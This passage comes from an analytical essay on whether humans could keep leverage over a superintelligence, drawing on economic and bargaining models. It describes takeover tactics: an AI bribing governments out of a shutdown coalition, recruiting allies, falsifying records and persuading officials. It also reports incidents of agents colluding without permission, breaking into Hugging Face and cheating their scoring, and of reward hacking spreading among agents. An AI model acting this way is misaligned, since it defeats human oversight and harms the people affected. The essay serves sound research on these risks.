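But Bengio and colleagues have good reason to worry that an AI sure of winning might use its strength to remove people's leverage over it. They argue that an AI that wants to preserve itself would have a reason to end its dependence on people and then stop them from switching it off. Mohseni's model treats θ and γ as given when the two sides bargain, but a real AI could spend some of its resources on robots, backup power and defences to improve its position before the next negotiation.

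### Does a more capable AI need people less?

Mohseni proves that exchange can't keep humans at the baseline once an AI is independent enough, but doesn't prove that AI will become that independent. Mohseni assumes that a more capable AI will need humans less, lose a smaller part of its output in a conflict with them, and bargain better, and that humans will have more to lose if bargaining fails. Under different assumptions, humans could keep their leverage indefinitely in the same model.

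Independence is the most important of these assumptions. An AI could be far better than people at mathematics and still need them to repair power lines, so κ would be high and θ low. This dependence would end only if AI could do all the work that people do and robots ran the whole supply chain for computing, from mines to chip factories. Mohseni acknowledges that new tasks for people might keep appearing instead. Continued dependence would support more hopeful models, such as the one in Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

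Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could manage without humans. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) considers it plausible that within five to ten years there will be a population of AI systems that could survive and grow on its own. Lee says in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Cotra, that this might never happen. They differ over the limits of today's humanoid robots and the importance of tacit knowledge, the skills that workers have but can't easily write down. Cotra also describes a later stage at which humans would be "worse than useless" for any physical goal. An AI at that stage would have no reason to pay for human labour at any price.

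The assumption seems most doubtful for the first years after a superintelligence appears. The system might be able to design better factories than people can but still need people to build the first ones. But it could probably learn or automate most of the remaining work eventually, and it would have a strong incentive to do so.

Whether people keep their leverage over an AI depends on what they can damage. If they could destroy only a fixed number of data centres, their leverage would shrink as the AI built more. But if they could cut the power to a tenth of all data centres, the damage would grow with the AI's output and γ would stay roughly the same. The AI could also reduce this leverage by building its own power stations or moving some of its equipment beyond people's reach.

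AI systems' capability and their independence from people can grow at different rates, so capability tests are a poor guide to how much leverage people have left. Mohseni recommends also tracking how much AI systems still depend on people for labour, chips and electricity.

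## What reasons could a superintelligence have to leave humans something?

A superintelligence that still wanted things people make could lose by robbing them, because people who expect to be robbed produce less. The economist Thompson argues from this that an AI far stronger than humanity, and indifferent to it, would probably not take everything. An AI that needed nothing from people might spare them for other reasons, such as finding conflict wasteful or caring about people a little.

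Thompson's model starts with an AI that people can punish, then removes people's protections one at a time. The AI wants zinc, which people own, and it can either buy it or steal it.

### When people can punish theft or move away

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI gains 6 by buying zinc and 10 by stealing it, but loses 5 if people respond to a theft by cutting its electricity or computing power. If people lose 20 from a theft and would lose 8 by punishing it, they will punish it, and the AI, foreseeing this, buys the zinc. If they would lose 30 by punishing it, they put up with the theft, so the AI steals.

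Thompson accepts that people would probably tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime. If people lose as much by punishing a small theft as by punishing a large one, the AI could steal 5 at a time and never give them a good enough reason to act.

Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby, and that people can move some of their production to a rival's territory. The local AI may then do better by skimming, which means taking little enough that people stay. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

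Competition between AIs protects people only if some rival would take less from them than the local AI does. Thompson assumes this, suggesting that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. People also have to be able to leave. An AI that could seize all their zinc could probably also close the roads, or agree with its rivals that each would send back anyone who fled.

### A bandit who stays

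If people can't leave, one AI has a monopoly on robbing them. Thompson still expects restraint, for a reason that comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who compared two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit would take whatever he left. A *stationary bandit*, who controls a territory for years, in effect taxes its people, taking only part of each harvest so that they have a reason to plant the next one.

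In Thompson's model, an AI that plunders gets S at once and a smaller amount, s, in every later period, because people who have lost everything produce little. An AI that taxes gets T in every period. The discount factor δ is the value to the AI of income in the next period compared with the same income now. Taxing forever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ),

and plundering is worth

S + δs/(1 − δ).

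Multiplying both by 1 − δ shows that taxing is at least as good when T ≥ (1 − δ)S + δs, which we can rearrange as

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if it values the next period at least two thirds as much as this one. If δ is 0.8, taxing is worth 200 and plundering 140. If δ is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and plundering 110.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers want to build AIs that care only about the near future, since these might be less likely to seek power or resist being switched off. This popular safety idea could backfire, because in this model short-sighted AIs are the ones that plunder.

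But a long life doesn't guarantee a high δ. If there is a 40% chance in each period that a rival will take over the territory, even an AI that cares equally about all periods would behave as if δ were 0.6, and would plunder. Fast growth has a similar effect. If the AI can use whatever it seizes to build more machines, and its resources grow by more than 50% per period, one unit now is worth more than 1.5 units next period, so δ is below two thirds. A new superintelligence might be both vulnerable to rivals and growing very fast, which would make the early years the most dangerous for humans.

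### When the AI can use what it seizes

The model also assumes that the AI earns less after plundering than by taxing. Thompson argues that plundered people would lose the incentive or the means to produce, and that comparative advantage would leave people some work the AI would rather not do itself. But an AI that took everything would own the mines, land and tools, and could use its own machines there.

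The table shows how patient the AI must be to prefer taxing, depending on what it could earn per period after plundering. S is still 100 and T is still 40.

| AI's income in each period after plundering | Lowest δ at which it would tax |
|---|---|
| 10 | 67% |
| 25 | 80% |
| 35 | 92% |
| 39 | 98% |
| 40 or more | None |

In the last row, plundering brings in 100 now and at least 40 in every later period, while taxing brings in only 40 each period. No amount of patience makes taxing better. The stationary bandit spares farmers because he can't farm the whole valley himself. So his restraint, like people's leverage in Mohseni's model, depends on how badly the stronger side would manage without the weaker side.

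Even a patient AI that needed people might not leave them much. Suppose they would produce 160 units if untaxed, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1.6 units. The AI collects the most, 40 units, by taxing them at 50%. People then produce 80 units and keep 40, a quarter of what they would have had without the AI. At 75%, they would produce only 40 units and the AI would collect 30, so it has no reason to set the tax that high.

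Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. An AI that owned people would have a reason to feed them, educate them and treat their illnesses, and no reason to be cruel for the sake of cruelty, because that would reduce their output. But this gives the AI no reason to look after anyone who will never work again. A stationary bandit might let the old and the disabled starve, unless their families worked less as a result.

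Thompson also suggests that the AI might bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would be willing to invest. As with other promises by the stronger side, this would work only if people could tell that the limit was real. In this case, the AI would want to convince them because it would gain from their investment.

### Payment before the goods exist

In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it doesn't care what people produce later. His solution, borrowed from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa, is for people to produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal. If the AI wants more, it has to pay them in advance to produce it.

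Suppose the AI would gain 10 from trade, 8 from ignoring people and using its time elsewhere, and 3 from stealing what little they have. It will pay in advance if goods delivered later are worth at least 80% as much to it as goods delivered now, because 80% of 10 is 8. Otherwise it ignores people, and they stay at subsistence level.

This form of leverage has an advantage over a strike, which fails if too many people go to work. The AI would take any surplus a farmer grew, so each farmer has a reason not to grow one, whatever the others do.

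The AI might have other ways to get the goods, though. It could threaten people into working, or take the mine and run it with machines. It could also pay for the zinc and then take back whatever people hadn't yet eaten or used. Thompson's model rules out taking back the payment because the game ends with the trade, but in practice both sides would still be there afterwards.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But if the AI could replace human labour, that alone would undo the last three protections. Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI only briefly. It would have little reason to steal, but it might poison the air or water as a side effect of its projects. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that they would be willing to pay more if the damage were worse. But they would need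 something to pay with, and a self-sufficient AI would have no use for anything they make.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) replies in *We don't trade with ants* that the reason isn't that ants have nothing to offer, since they could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving pests off crops or checking a wall for leaks.

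Ants would also be cheap to hire. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, so Grace guesses that $5 worth of sugar would hire them, while an American cleaner costs around $35 an hour. A colony that strips a 1.5 kg carcass in three weeks moves about 70 g a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria.

We don't hire ants, because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. They may also lack the memory to keep a promise. Even a simple offer, such as honey in the garden if they all left the kitchen, would help both sides if they could understand it. An AI could communicate with us, so it wouldn't face this obstacle to bargaining.

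Grace is right that weakness alone doesn't make someone useless. But the ants in her example could be useful to us because they can reach places we can't, whereas an AI may eventually be able to do everything that people do. Grace accepts that people would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us, but she expects people to keep some niche jobs for a while.

*But why would the AI kill us?*, written partly in response to Grace, argues that trade would end once the AI could turn people's atoms into a better trading partner. On this view, people keep cows only because nobody can yet turn the same material into something more useful. If people kept niche jobs for decades before trade ended, they could use the time to secure better protection, but they would have little chance to do so if the jobs lasted only months.

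Grace points out that even a creature with no skills can offer to get out of the way, which saves the other side the trouble of removing it. People might still be able to make that offer even if their labour were worth nothing.

### Peace because fighting is wasteful

Another argument for optimism is that an AI with goals unlike ours would gain little by attacking us. A very capable AI could earn a lot of money by selling its work and buy what it wanted. Since war is risky and wasteful, the AI would prefer a settlement even if it expected to win.

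This is a good reason to expect peace while the AI could still lose, or while a war would damage things it needs. It is less useful for predicting the terms. As in Fearon's model, the AI would concede no more than it would lose by fighting. If a superintelligence was certain to win and would lose 0.1% of its resources in a war, it would leave people at most 0.1% of those resources. Eight billion people would need about 4% of the world's land even if they lived as densely as people in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre. An AI that controlled only Earth would therefore lose less by removing most of them than by leaving them that land.

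Once the AI controls the Solar System, 4% of Earth's land would be a tiny part of what it has. But removing people would probably be easier by then too. The best time to settle is therefore early, when the AI would still lose a lot in a fight, although Earth's land and energy would also matter most to it then.

An attack might also bring the AI benefits that a settlement wouldn't. *But why would the AI kill us?* mentions the energy stored in living things and the sunlight that reaches Earth. It also argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first. Even an AI with no use for Earth's resources would have this motive to prevent a rival. But it might be able to do so without killing anyone, by closing the chip factories and watching the laboratories. An indifferent AI would choose whichever method took fewer resources and was more reliable.

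### One law for people and machines

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about what AIs want and more about whether they obey the law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares living among far more capable machines to choosing a country to retire to. A retired person has few skills to sell and cares mainly that the locals respect property. If AIs kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, he argues, people's "retirement income" could buy them a comfortable life in a very rich world.

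An AI might support a law protecting human property because the law would also protect its own. Suppose an AI owns 100 and would get 1 as its share if AIs seized everything people own. If the seizure raised the chance that other AIs would later take everything it has by more than one percentage point, it would lose on average. AIs may also expect newer models to overtake them, which would give them a reason to oppose any custom of robbing whoever has become obsolete.

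But AIs could agree to respect each other's property and not people's. Europeans in North America did much the same when they broke treaties and took land from tribes that could no longer resist, while their laws went on protecting their own farms. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, cites these treaties as evidence that honour often fails to make the stronger side keep its word when power is very unequal. It adds that Europeans mostly kept some of their agreements with other tribes. So the law can sometimes protect a weak group, but the strong can feel safe without protecting everyone.

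A commenter on Hanson's post objected that for most of history elites used their power to cheat, and that fair markets arose only where something stopped them. On this view, Hanson's law might work among many competing AIs but not under a single dominant one. This seems right, because an AI that owned nearly everything and had no equals would have nobody to fear.

If the law did hold, people could do very well. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many of a person's descendants alive, even among much richer neighbours. For example, $10,000 earning 5% a year above inflation would grow to about $1.3 million in a century. But AIs might bid up the price of things people need, such as land. If a hectare costs $10,000 today and its price rises 7% a year above inflation, the $1.3 million will buy only about 0.15 hectares. Owning the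 hectare from the start would protect a family from this price rise, but property law wouldn't help families that had no savings or land.

*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies to Hanson that values also matter because people gain from trading with the world economy, but would gain far more if that economy were directed above all at pleasing them.

### An AI that is easily satisfied

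Some goals need only limited resources. An AI might want to prove a particular theorem, or to keep itself running on a few well-protected computers. Such an AI could leave people roughly what they have now, even if it didn't care about them or want anything from them.

Developers might find it hard to build or keep an AI that leaves humans something. Yudkowsky compares a capable AI to Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn. It does so because holding on to pawns usually helps it win, not because its programmers gave it a passion for them. A version that let its opponent have a few would be more complicated to write. He expects the same of AIs that companies train to solve harder and harder problems.

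He also expects training to produce many goals, perhaps a hundred, and more energy could always help a little with at least one of them. If each of a hundred goals independently has a 95% chance of being easy to satisfy, the chance that all of them are is only 0.6%. But the same training process shapes all the goals, so they may well resemble each other. If 95% of AIs had only goals that are easy to satisfy and the other 5% had none, the chance that all hundred are easy to satisfy would be 95%. His argument is a good reason not to count on an easily satisfied AI, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

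An AI with a limited goal may also want a great deal of security. Suppose a small data centre gives it a 99% chance of continuing to run, and taking over the world's power stations would raise this to 99.9%. An AI that cared about nothing else would take the power stations, even though it needs very little electricity. It would leave people alone only if they posed almost no danger to it, or if its attempt to take over might fail.

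### An AI that cares a little

A superintelligence that cared even slightly about people might spare them if doing so took few resources. The human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

If a superintelligence cares slightly about humans, what they get depends on how it divides resources among its goals. Suppose humans make up one millionth of what it cares about. If it divides the Sun's output in proportion, they get about 2,200 times as much sunlight as Earth receives today. But if it uses each unit of energy where that unit best serves its values, they might get nothing, because every unit may do more for its main goal. People do something like the first when they set aside part of their income for charity. Nobody knows which a superintelligence would do.

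One reason to expect a superintelligence to care somewhat about humans is that developers train AI systems on human writing, which is full of sympathy for others, and then train them further to be helpful. Another is that people show some kindness to animals they could easily kill. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues, however, that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it fully share human values.

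That may be too strong, since an AI could keep people alive out of many different feelings towards them. But it might still treat them badly. People who are fond of dogs have bred some that struggle to breathe. An AI that liked having people around might prefer them smaller, more obedient or easier to entertain, and could remake them that way. It might also decide that it would enjoy puppets just as much.

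If an AI cared slightly about people, that care would protect them least during a takeover. Once the AI was secure, it could probably wait a while for their sake, because the expansion of the universe carries only about one five-billionth of the reachable galaxies out of reach each year. But an AI racing against a rival could lose everything by waiting a week, so it might kill a great many people whom it would have spared a few years later.

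### Help from other possible worlds

Some people hope that humans who succeed in building a safe superintelligence could help humans who fail, even if the two groups live in different possible worlds. The successful humans, who might control many planets, would simulate worlds in which a misaligned AI had just taken over, in enough detail that the AI couldn't tell whether its world was real. If the AI left the simulated people alone, the successful humans would give it ten real planets.

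An AI that had really taken over would know that it might be in such a simulation. By sparing Earth, it would give up one planet if its world was real and gain ten if it was simulated. It should therefore spare Earth if it thinks the chance that it is being tested this way is greater than 1 in 11, or about 9%.

In a related idea called *acausal trade*, two parties who can never communicate might each do something for the other because each can predict what the other will do. Suppose humans succeed in 10% of possible worlds and an AI takes over in the other 90%. If the AI gives up one planet in each world it controls, the humans have to offer more than nine in each of theirs. If humans succeed in only one world in a billion, they have to offer about a billion planets, which is still a small part of one galaxy. But if success is as unlikely as 75 coin tosses all landing heads, they have to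 offer about 4 × 10²² planets, probably more than there are stars within reach.

A person who gives humanity a 10% chance of success can't simply assume that humans succeed in 10% of the worlds that resemble ours, because they may be unsure whether the technical problem is easy or hard. If it is hard, humans might fail in nearly all of those worlds, and an AI that had taken over would probably know this.

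*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* makes a more basic objection to deals of this kind. A superintelligence has a reason to keep a bargain only with someone who can tell whether it will. The paper compares this to buying a used car for $8,000 that would be worth $10,000 if it worked and nothing if it didn't. A salesman who knows the buyer can't tell the difference will offer a broken car. Similarly, if people would release an AI whether or not it planned to share the universe with them, it gains nothing by sharing. This is a strong objection to releasing an AI in exchange for a promise, but it is weaker against the simulation proposal, because the successful humans would reward the AI only after watching what it did, with a superintelligence of their own to help them judge.

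The proposal has other problems. The successful humans would already be safe, so they would have no selfish reason to give up planets for people in other worlds, and no promise made today can bind them. The AI might also think that its simulators, if they exist, want something different. If it did decide to please them, it might use as few resources as possible, perhaps by storing brain scans instead of keeping people alive. It might still kill billions during its takeover if that improved its chance of winning a whole universe. The idea gives people some hope, but it relies on an AI reasoning carefully about unlikely possibilities and happening to draw the right conclusion.

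### What people would live on

People's lives would be very different depending on which of these reasons the AI had. In the table, a reason counts as exchange if the AI gains something, or avoids a loss, by leaving people something. The other two reasons depend on what the AI wants.

| Why the AI leaves people something | Kind of reason | What people would probably have |
|---|---|---|
| They can punish theft | Exchange | Roughly what they had before AI, or more, apart from thefts too small to punish |
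| They can move to a rival AI | Exchange | Slightly more than the rival would leave them |
| It taxes them | Exchange | Enough to keep workers productive |
| It pays for goods in advance | Exchange | The price of the goods if the AI is patient, and subsistence if not |
| Fighting is wasteful | Exchange | At most what it would lose by removing them |
| It needs a law that also protects them | Exchange | Whatever their property will buy |
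| It is easily satisfied | AI's values | Roughly what they have now, unless it sees them as a danger |
| It cares about them slightly | AI's values | Anything from captivity to great wealth |
| It hopes for a reward from another world | Exchange | One planet, or storage as brain scans |

These nine reasons can fail together, so treating them as independent overstates the chance that at least one works. That chance would be 87% if each had an independent 20% chance of working. Moving to a rival, paying taxes and selling goods in advance all stop protecting people once machines can do their work. The threat of punishment and the losses from fighting both deter an AI less as it grows stronger, and a shared law may also weaken as a deterrent if one AI outgrows the rest. An AI that was easily satisfied or cared about people could go on sparing them even then, but they could not make it continue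 if its goals changed.

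## Could humans unite against a superintelligence, or set AI systems against each other?

People would depend less on an AI's needs and goals if they could change the balance of power. They could unite against it before it became stronger than all of them combined, or they could try to make several AI systems restrain each other.

Humans would have limited time to unite against a superintelligence. Suppose ten countries have a combined strength of 100, and an AI has a strength of 30 that doubles every month. If the countries unite, they can defeat the AI during roughly the first seven weeks. After that, even a perfect alliance would be too weak, so the AI can win by delaying them until then.

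### Buying off a coalition for five cents

An outsider can sometimes defeat a group very cheaply, even when every member would be better off if they stayed united. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes a property developer who wants to buy a green space from three neighbours on terrible terms and needs two of them to vote for the sale.

The method also works on larger groups. Suppose five people vote, three yes votes are enough, and each voter will lose $100 if the sale goes ahead. The developer promises each of them one cent for voting yes, plus $100 if that vote decides the outcome.

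| Other voters who vote yes | Result of voting yes | Result of voting no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Gain of $0.01 | No change |
| Exactly 2 | Gain of $0.01, after losing $100 and receiving $100.01 | No change |
| 3 or 4 | Loss of $99.99 | Loss of $100 |

In every row, a voter gains one cent by voting yes. All five therefore vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer pays five cents for a decision that costs the voters $500. Talking beforehand doesn't help them, because a voter who has promised to vote no still gains a cent by voting yes.

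An AI could make a similar offer to countries that could shut it down only by acting together. Each government would get something small for staying out, such as a new drug, and a promise of something enormous if the AI survived only because of its absence. The weaker generals turned down the strongest one because they saw that joining him would make him unbeatable, but a government with many possible allies may think its own choice makes no difference.

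The developer never pays the $100, but the voters have to believe that it would. If they think they have only a 50% chance of getting the $100, a cent is too little to tempt anyone who thinks they have more than a 1 in 5,000 chance of casting the decisive vote. An AI would find it especially hard to make this promise believable, because if a government's absence let the AI take over, that government would have no way to collect.

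A superintelligence might not need the promise, though. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) finds that the cheapest way to buy votes is to publicly offer small bribes to a large majority of the voters. Each voter accepts because he expects the proposal to pass whatever he does. If governments expected each other to give in, small payments in advance could be enough.

In practice, influence is sometimes cheap. Dal Bó cites American data in which some interest groups received benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent. This fits the theory, although politicians may have had other reasons to help these groups.

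Groups can make themselves harder to buy. The developer's scheme fails if the vote has to be unanimous, because every voter can then block the sale and the developer has to compensate all five, a total of $500. Votes are also more expensive to buy when voters are held accountable for them. In the example with three neighbours, if each of them also loses $20 just by voting yes, perhaps because friends find out, the developer has to pay $60 instead of three cents. Voters could also sign a contract that fines anyone who votes yes, if somebody can enforce it.

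Countries could copy the last two measures by making public commitments and penalising any member that stays out. The equivalent of a unanimous vote would be to let any one country shut down the AI alone. This would be much harder to arrange, since the AI's computers might all be in one or two countries.

### Talking people out of resisting

An AI could also weaken a coalition by persuading some members that there is no danger. Current systems are already good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) pools 16,088 conversations and finds that frontier AI systems changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders, including professional canvassers. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), AI models shifted opinions on immigration by an average of 0.203 points on the study's scale, compared with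 0.135 for human persuasion.

AI can also change what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments with 14,779 British adults in which AI models tried, with sizable effects, to get people to donate money or to sign a real petition with their own name and email address.

Most of these people probably had little at stake. A government that knew an AI was its opponent would be more suspicious, and its advisers would argue back. Negotiation also differs from persuasion because the other side has its own interests to defend.

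But a small effect on each member can have a large effect on a coalition. Suppose six countries must all act together, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding firm. The chance that all six do is 53%. If the AI lowers each country's chance to 80%, the chance that all six hold firm falls to 26%. With four spare members, so that any six of ten countries were enough, the coalition would have a 97% chance of success even if each country's chance were 80%.

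### When the AIs are only as capable as people

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems could beat humanity without being superintelligent, if they were about as capable as people and there were enough of them. Training a large model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Using another researcher's estimates, Karnofsky calculates that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

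That would be over 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, buy or rent more computers and find ways to run on less computing power, so there might soon be billions of them.

People could switch off the AIs' computers if they noticed the threat in time. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs might recruit human allies through threats, deception or promises of better treatment later. These allies would rent property and servers in their own names, making the operation hard for the authorities to spot. The AIs might also falsify a company's records to show normal work while they used its machines for something else.

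He expects some warning signs, but thinks they could resemble those before a revolution, when most people who want to rebel stay quiet until they see a chance of winning. A late warning is even less useful if the AIs work faster than people. In the three days that governments need to arrange a summit, an AI that works 100 times as fast as a person could do 300 days of human work.

People would probably rely on AI to detect and resist an AI attack, and Karnofsky points out that the AI systems helping them might be on the other side. Investigators have already faced a mild version of this problem. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR, an evaluation organisation, had over a thousand very long transcripts to study, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models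 involved in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They didn't catch the model lying to them, but they couldn't rule out that it had.

Karnofsky acknowledges that he is assuming the AIs would coordinate against people. Several hundred million copies that had different owners and goals wouldn't be one army, any more than several hundred million people are. He replies to those who hope for a balance of power among AIs that only the totals on each side matter if the AIs don't share human goals and are willing to work together, but this leaves open whether they would be willing.

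### Agreements that humans couldn't join

Yudkowsky argues that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out, because they could reason reliably about each other's code and people couldn't.

Players that can read each other's code could cooperate where talking wouldn't be enough, such as in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players are programs that follow the rule "cooperate if I can prove that the other program will cooperate with me". Both can then cooperate, and neither gains by switching to a program that cheats, because the other would see the change.

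A group of AIs might commit themselves never to attack anyone who had provably made the same commitment. People couldn't take part in this kind of agreement, because nobody can read a human brain well enough to prove what its owner will do. People also might not understand the AIs' code well enough to check the AIs' commitments.

However, being able to make firm commitments doesn't guarantee agreement. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs, Alice and Bob, that want the same resource. Alice might adopt a program that demands everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, her program insists on at least half and fights if Bob refuses. Bob might commit to a high demand before Alice is ready, and Alice might refuse to look at his commitments so that he can't gain by making them. If Alice is committed to demanding 50% and Bob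 70%, the bargaining fails.

Greater intelligence might not help AI systems reach a deal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that two superintelligences could have different standards for an acceptable deal, especially if their developers trained them separately. Suppose one plan is worth 9 to the first AI and 4 to the second, while another is worth 6 to each. The first AI insists on the larger total and the second on equality. If each has committed to refusing anything else, to avoid being exploited, both could end up with nothing. They could bargain over which standard to use, but then they would face the same problem.

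People also seem to learn different standards from their surroundings. In the ultimatum game, average offers ranged from 25% to 57% of the total across fifteen small-scale societies, compared with 42% to 48% among Western university students. Superintelligences might reason their way to a common standard more easily than people do, but their developers can't count on this.

Humans wouldn't necessarily benefit if AIs failed to reach agreements with each other. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war even though both saw it as a catastrophe. Such a war would have killed many people in countries that had no part in the dispute, and a war between superintelligences could be far more destructive.

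Other critics of Yudkowsky's argument doubt that AIs would take the same side. Coordination takes effort, and AIs will probably get better at it gradually, so people might see power becoming concentrated and have time to respond. Systems from different companies would have different goals, and even copies of one model might each seek resources for themselves. An AI might then gain more by allying with some group of people than with other AIs. People could also offer it contracts under a legal system they have reasons to uphold, whereas AIs conspiring to break the law have less reason to trust each other.

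These critics add that wealth, company revenue and national power are usually spread among many holders, and that one holder rarely has more than 80%. But power is spread much less evenly among biological species, which may be the better comparison. Gradual change isn't necessarily safe either, since people have known about climate change for decades and still struggle to act on it. An AI's power could also jump without a jump in its intelligence, just as people acquired nuclear weapons without becoming cleverer.

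### Would rival AIs need humans?

Weak actors sometimes survive because stronger actors need their help to keep one another in check. The table uses Acemoglu and colleagues' model to show when humans might have this role. Like the model, it assumes that the stronger side always wins and that promises aren't binding. The numbers are invented.

| Powers of the AIs | Power of humans | Who survives |
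|---|---|---|
| 50 and 45 | 10 | Both AIs and humans |
| 50 and 45 | 4 | Only the AI with 50 |
| 42, 35 and 30 | 10 | Humans and the AIs with 35 and 30 |
| 42, 35 and 30 | 4 | All three AIs, but not humans |

In the first row, neither AI can win alone. The AI with 45 won't help the other one eliminate humans, because it would be eliminated next. Humans won't help either AI eliminate the other, for the same reason. In the third row, the two weaker AIs would rather partner with humans than with the strongest AI, because humans take a smaller share. Humans are also strong enough to stop either of those two AIs from eliminating the other afterwards.

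Humans lose this protection when their power falls to 4, because that is less than the gap of 5 between the two AIs they would have to keep in check. So humans could survive with much less power than the AIs, but only if the AIs were closely matched. If superintelligences were millions of times as powerful as humanity, even a tiny difference between two of them could be larger than all human power.

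A weak AI could also do the same job as humans. One of the AIs might develop a weapon, such as a virus, that kills people but not machines. It could then eliminate humans without defeating its rivals first, although it might not want to if it still needed human help against them.

The result in the first row also depends on the AIs being unable to make binding promises. While humans survive, the two AIs get about 48% and 43% of the resources. If they could bind themselves to leave each other alone, they could eliminate humans and get 53% and 47% instead. So if superintelligences can make the agreements that Yudkowsky expects, they don't need humans to keep the peace between them.

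People might still break up a conspiracy by rewarding any AI that reports it. If ten AIs are plotting and each independently has a 10% chance of informing on the others, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. But if all ten are copies of one model and reason alike, the chance could be close to 10%. People would also have to tell true reports from false ones, which would be hard if the AIs understood the evidence much better than people did.

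### How groups of AI agents behave today

The July incident offers some evidence about whether AI agents will act together without permission. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored so that they could cheat.

The agents had a collective action problem, since each could have left the work to the others, but METR noticed no free-riding. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so would probably ruin their own chances. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. When impersonation became a problem, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. Many realised that the attack was outside their task, but METR found only a handful that considered alerting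 a human and none that alerted one.

Their coordination was also clumsy at times. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another told everyone to leave its work alone, but later found that the work had changed.

The incident shows that present AI agents can organise on a large scale without anyone asking them to. It is much weaker evidence about rival superintelligences. About 95% of the agents were copies of one model, many of them had the same problem to solve, and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, so they had little reason to cheat each other. The agreements in Yudkowsky's argument would also require proof that each party will keep its promises, and a cryptographic signature proves only who sent a message.

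AI agents that work for different people often coordinate badly. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a single agent that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64%.

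Larger teams often did little. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents based on some other models cancelled or cut back each other's jobs without consent about four to seven times per session. For four of the five models, teams booking urgent clinic appointments did at least as well without messaging as with it.

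But simple instructions fixed some of these failures. In another setting, agents had to get software changes approved before a deadline, and the teams achieved about 80% of the best possible result. When Paliskara and colleagues gave every agent the same order of priorities and had a team leader drop the last item, the teams reached 97%, slightly more than the single agent achieved. If instructions can improve coordination this much in present systems, those systems' failures are weak evidence that superintelligences would coordinate badly.

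Similarity can even hinder coordination. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents using one model completed an average of 6.0 out of eight jobs. The average fell to 5.1 when every agent saw the same number, but rose to 7.25 when each agent saw a different one. Agents that think alike probably tend to make the same choice when they see the same thing, so they need some difference between them to divide the work. Copies of a superintelligence could presumably work this out themselves.

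Bad behaviour can spread among agents without any agreement. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. With one OpenAI model, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

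This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use some AI systems to police others. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat.

The models also differed from each other, which supports the view that AIs won't automatically take the same side. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so a model that is honest in one setting may not be in another.

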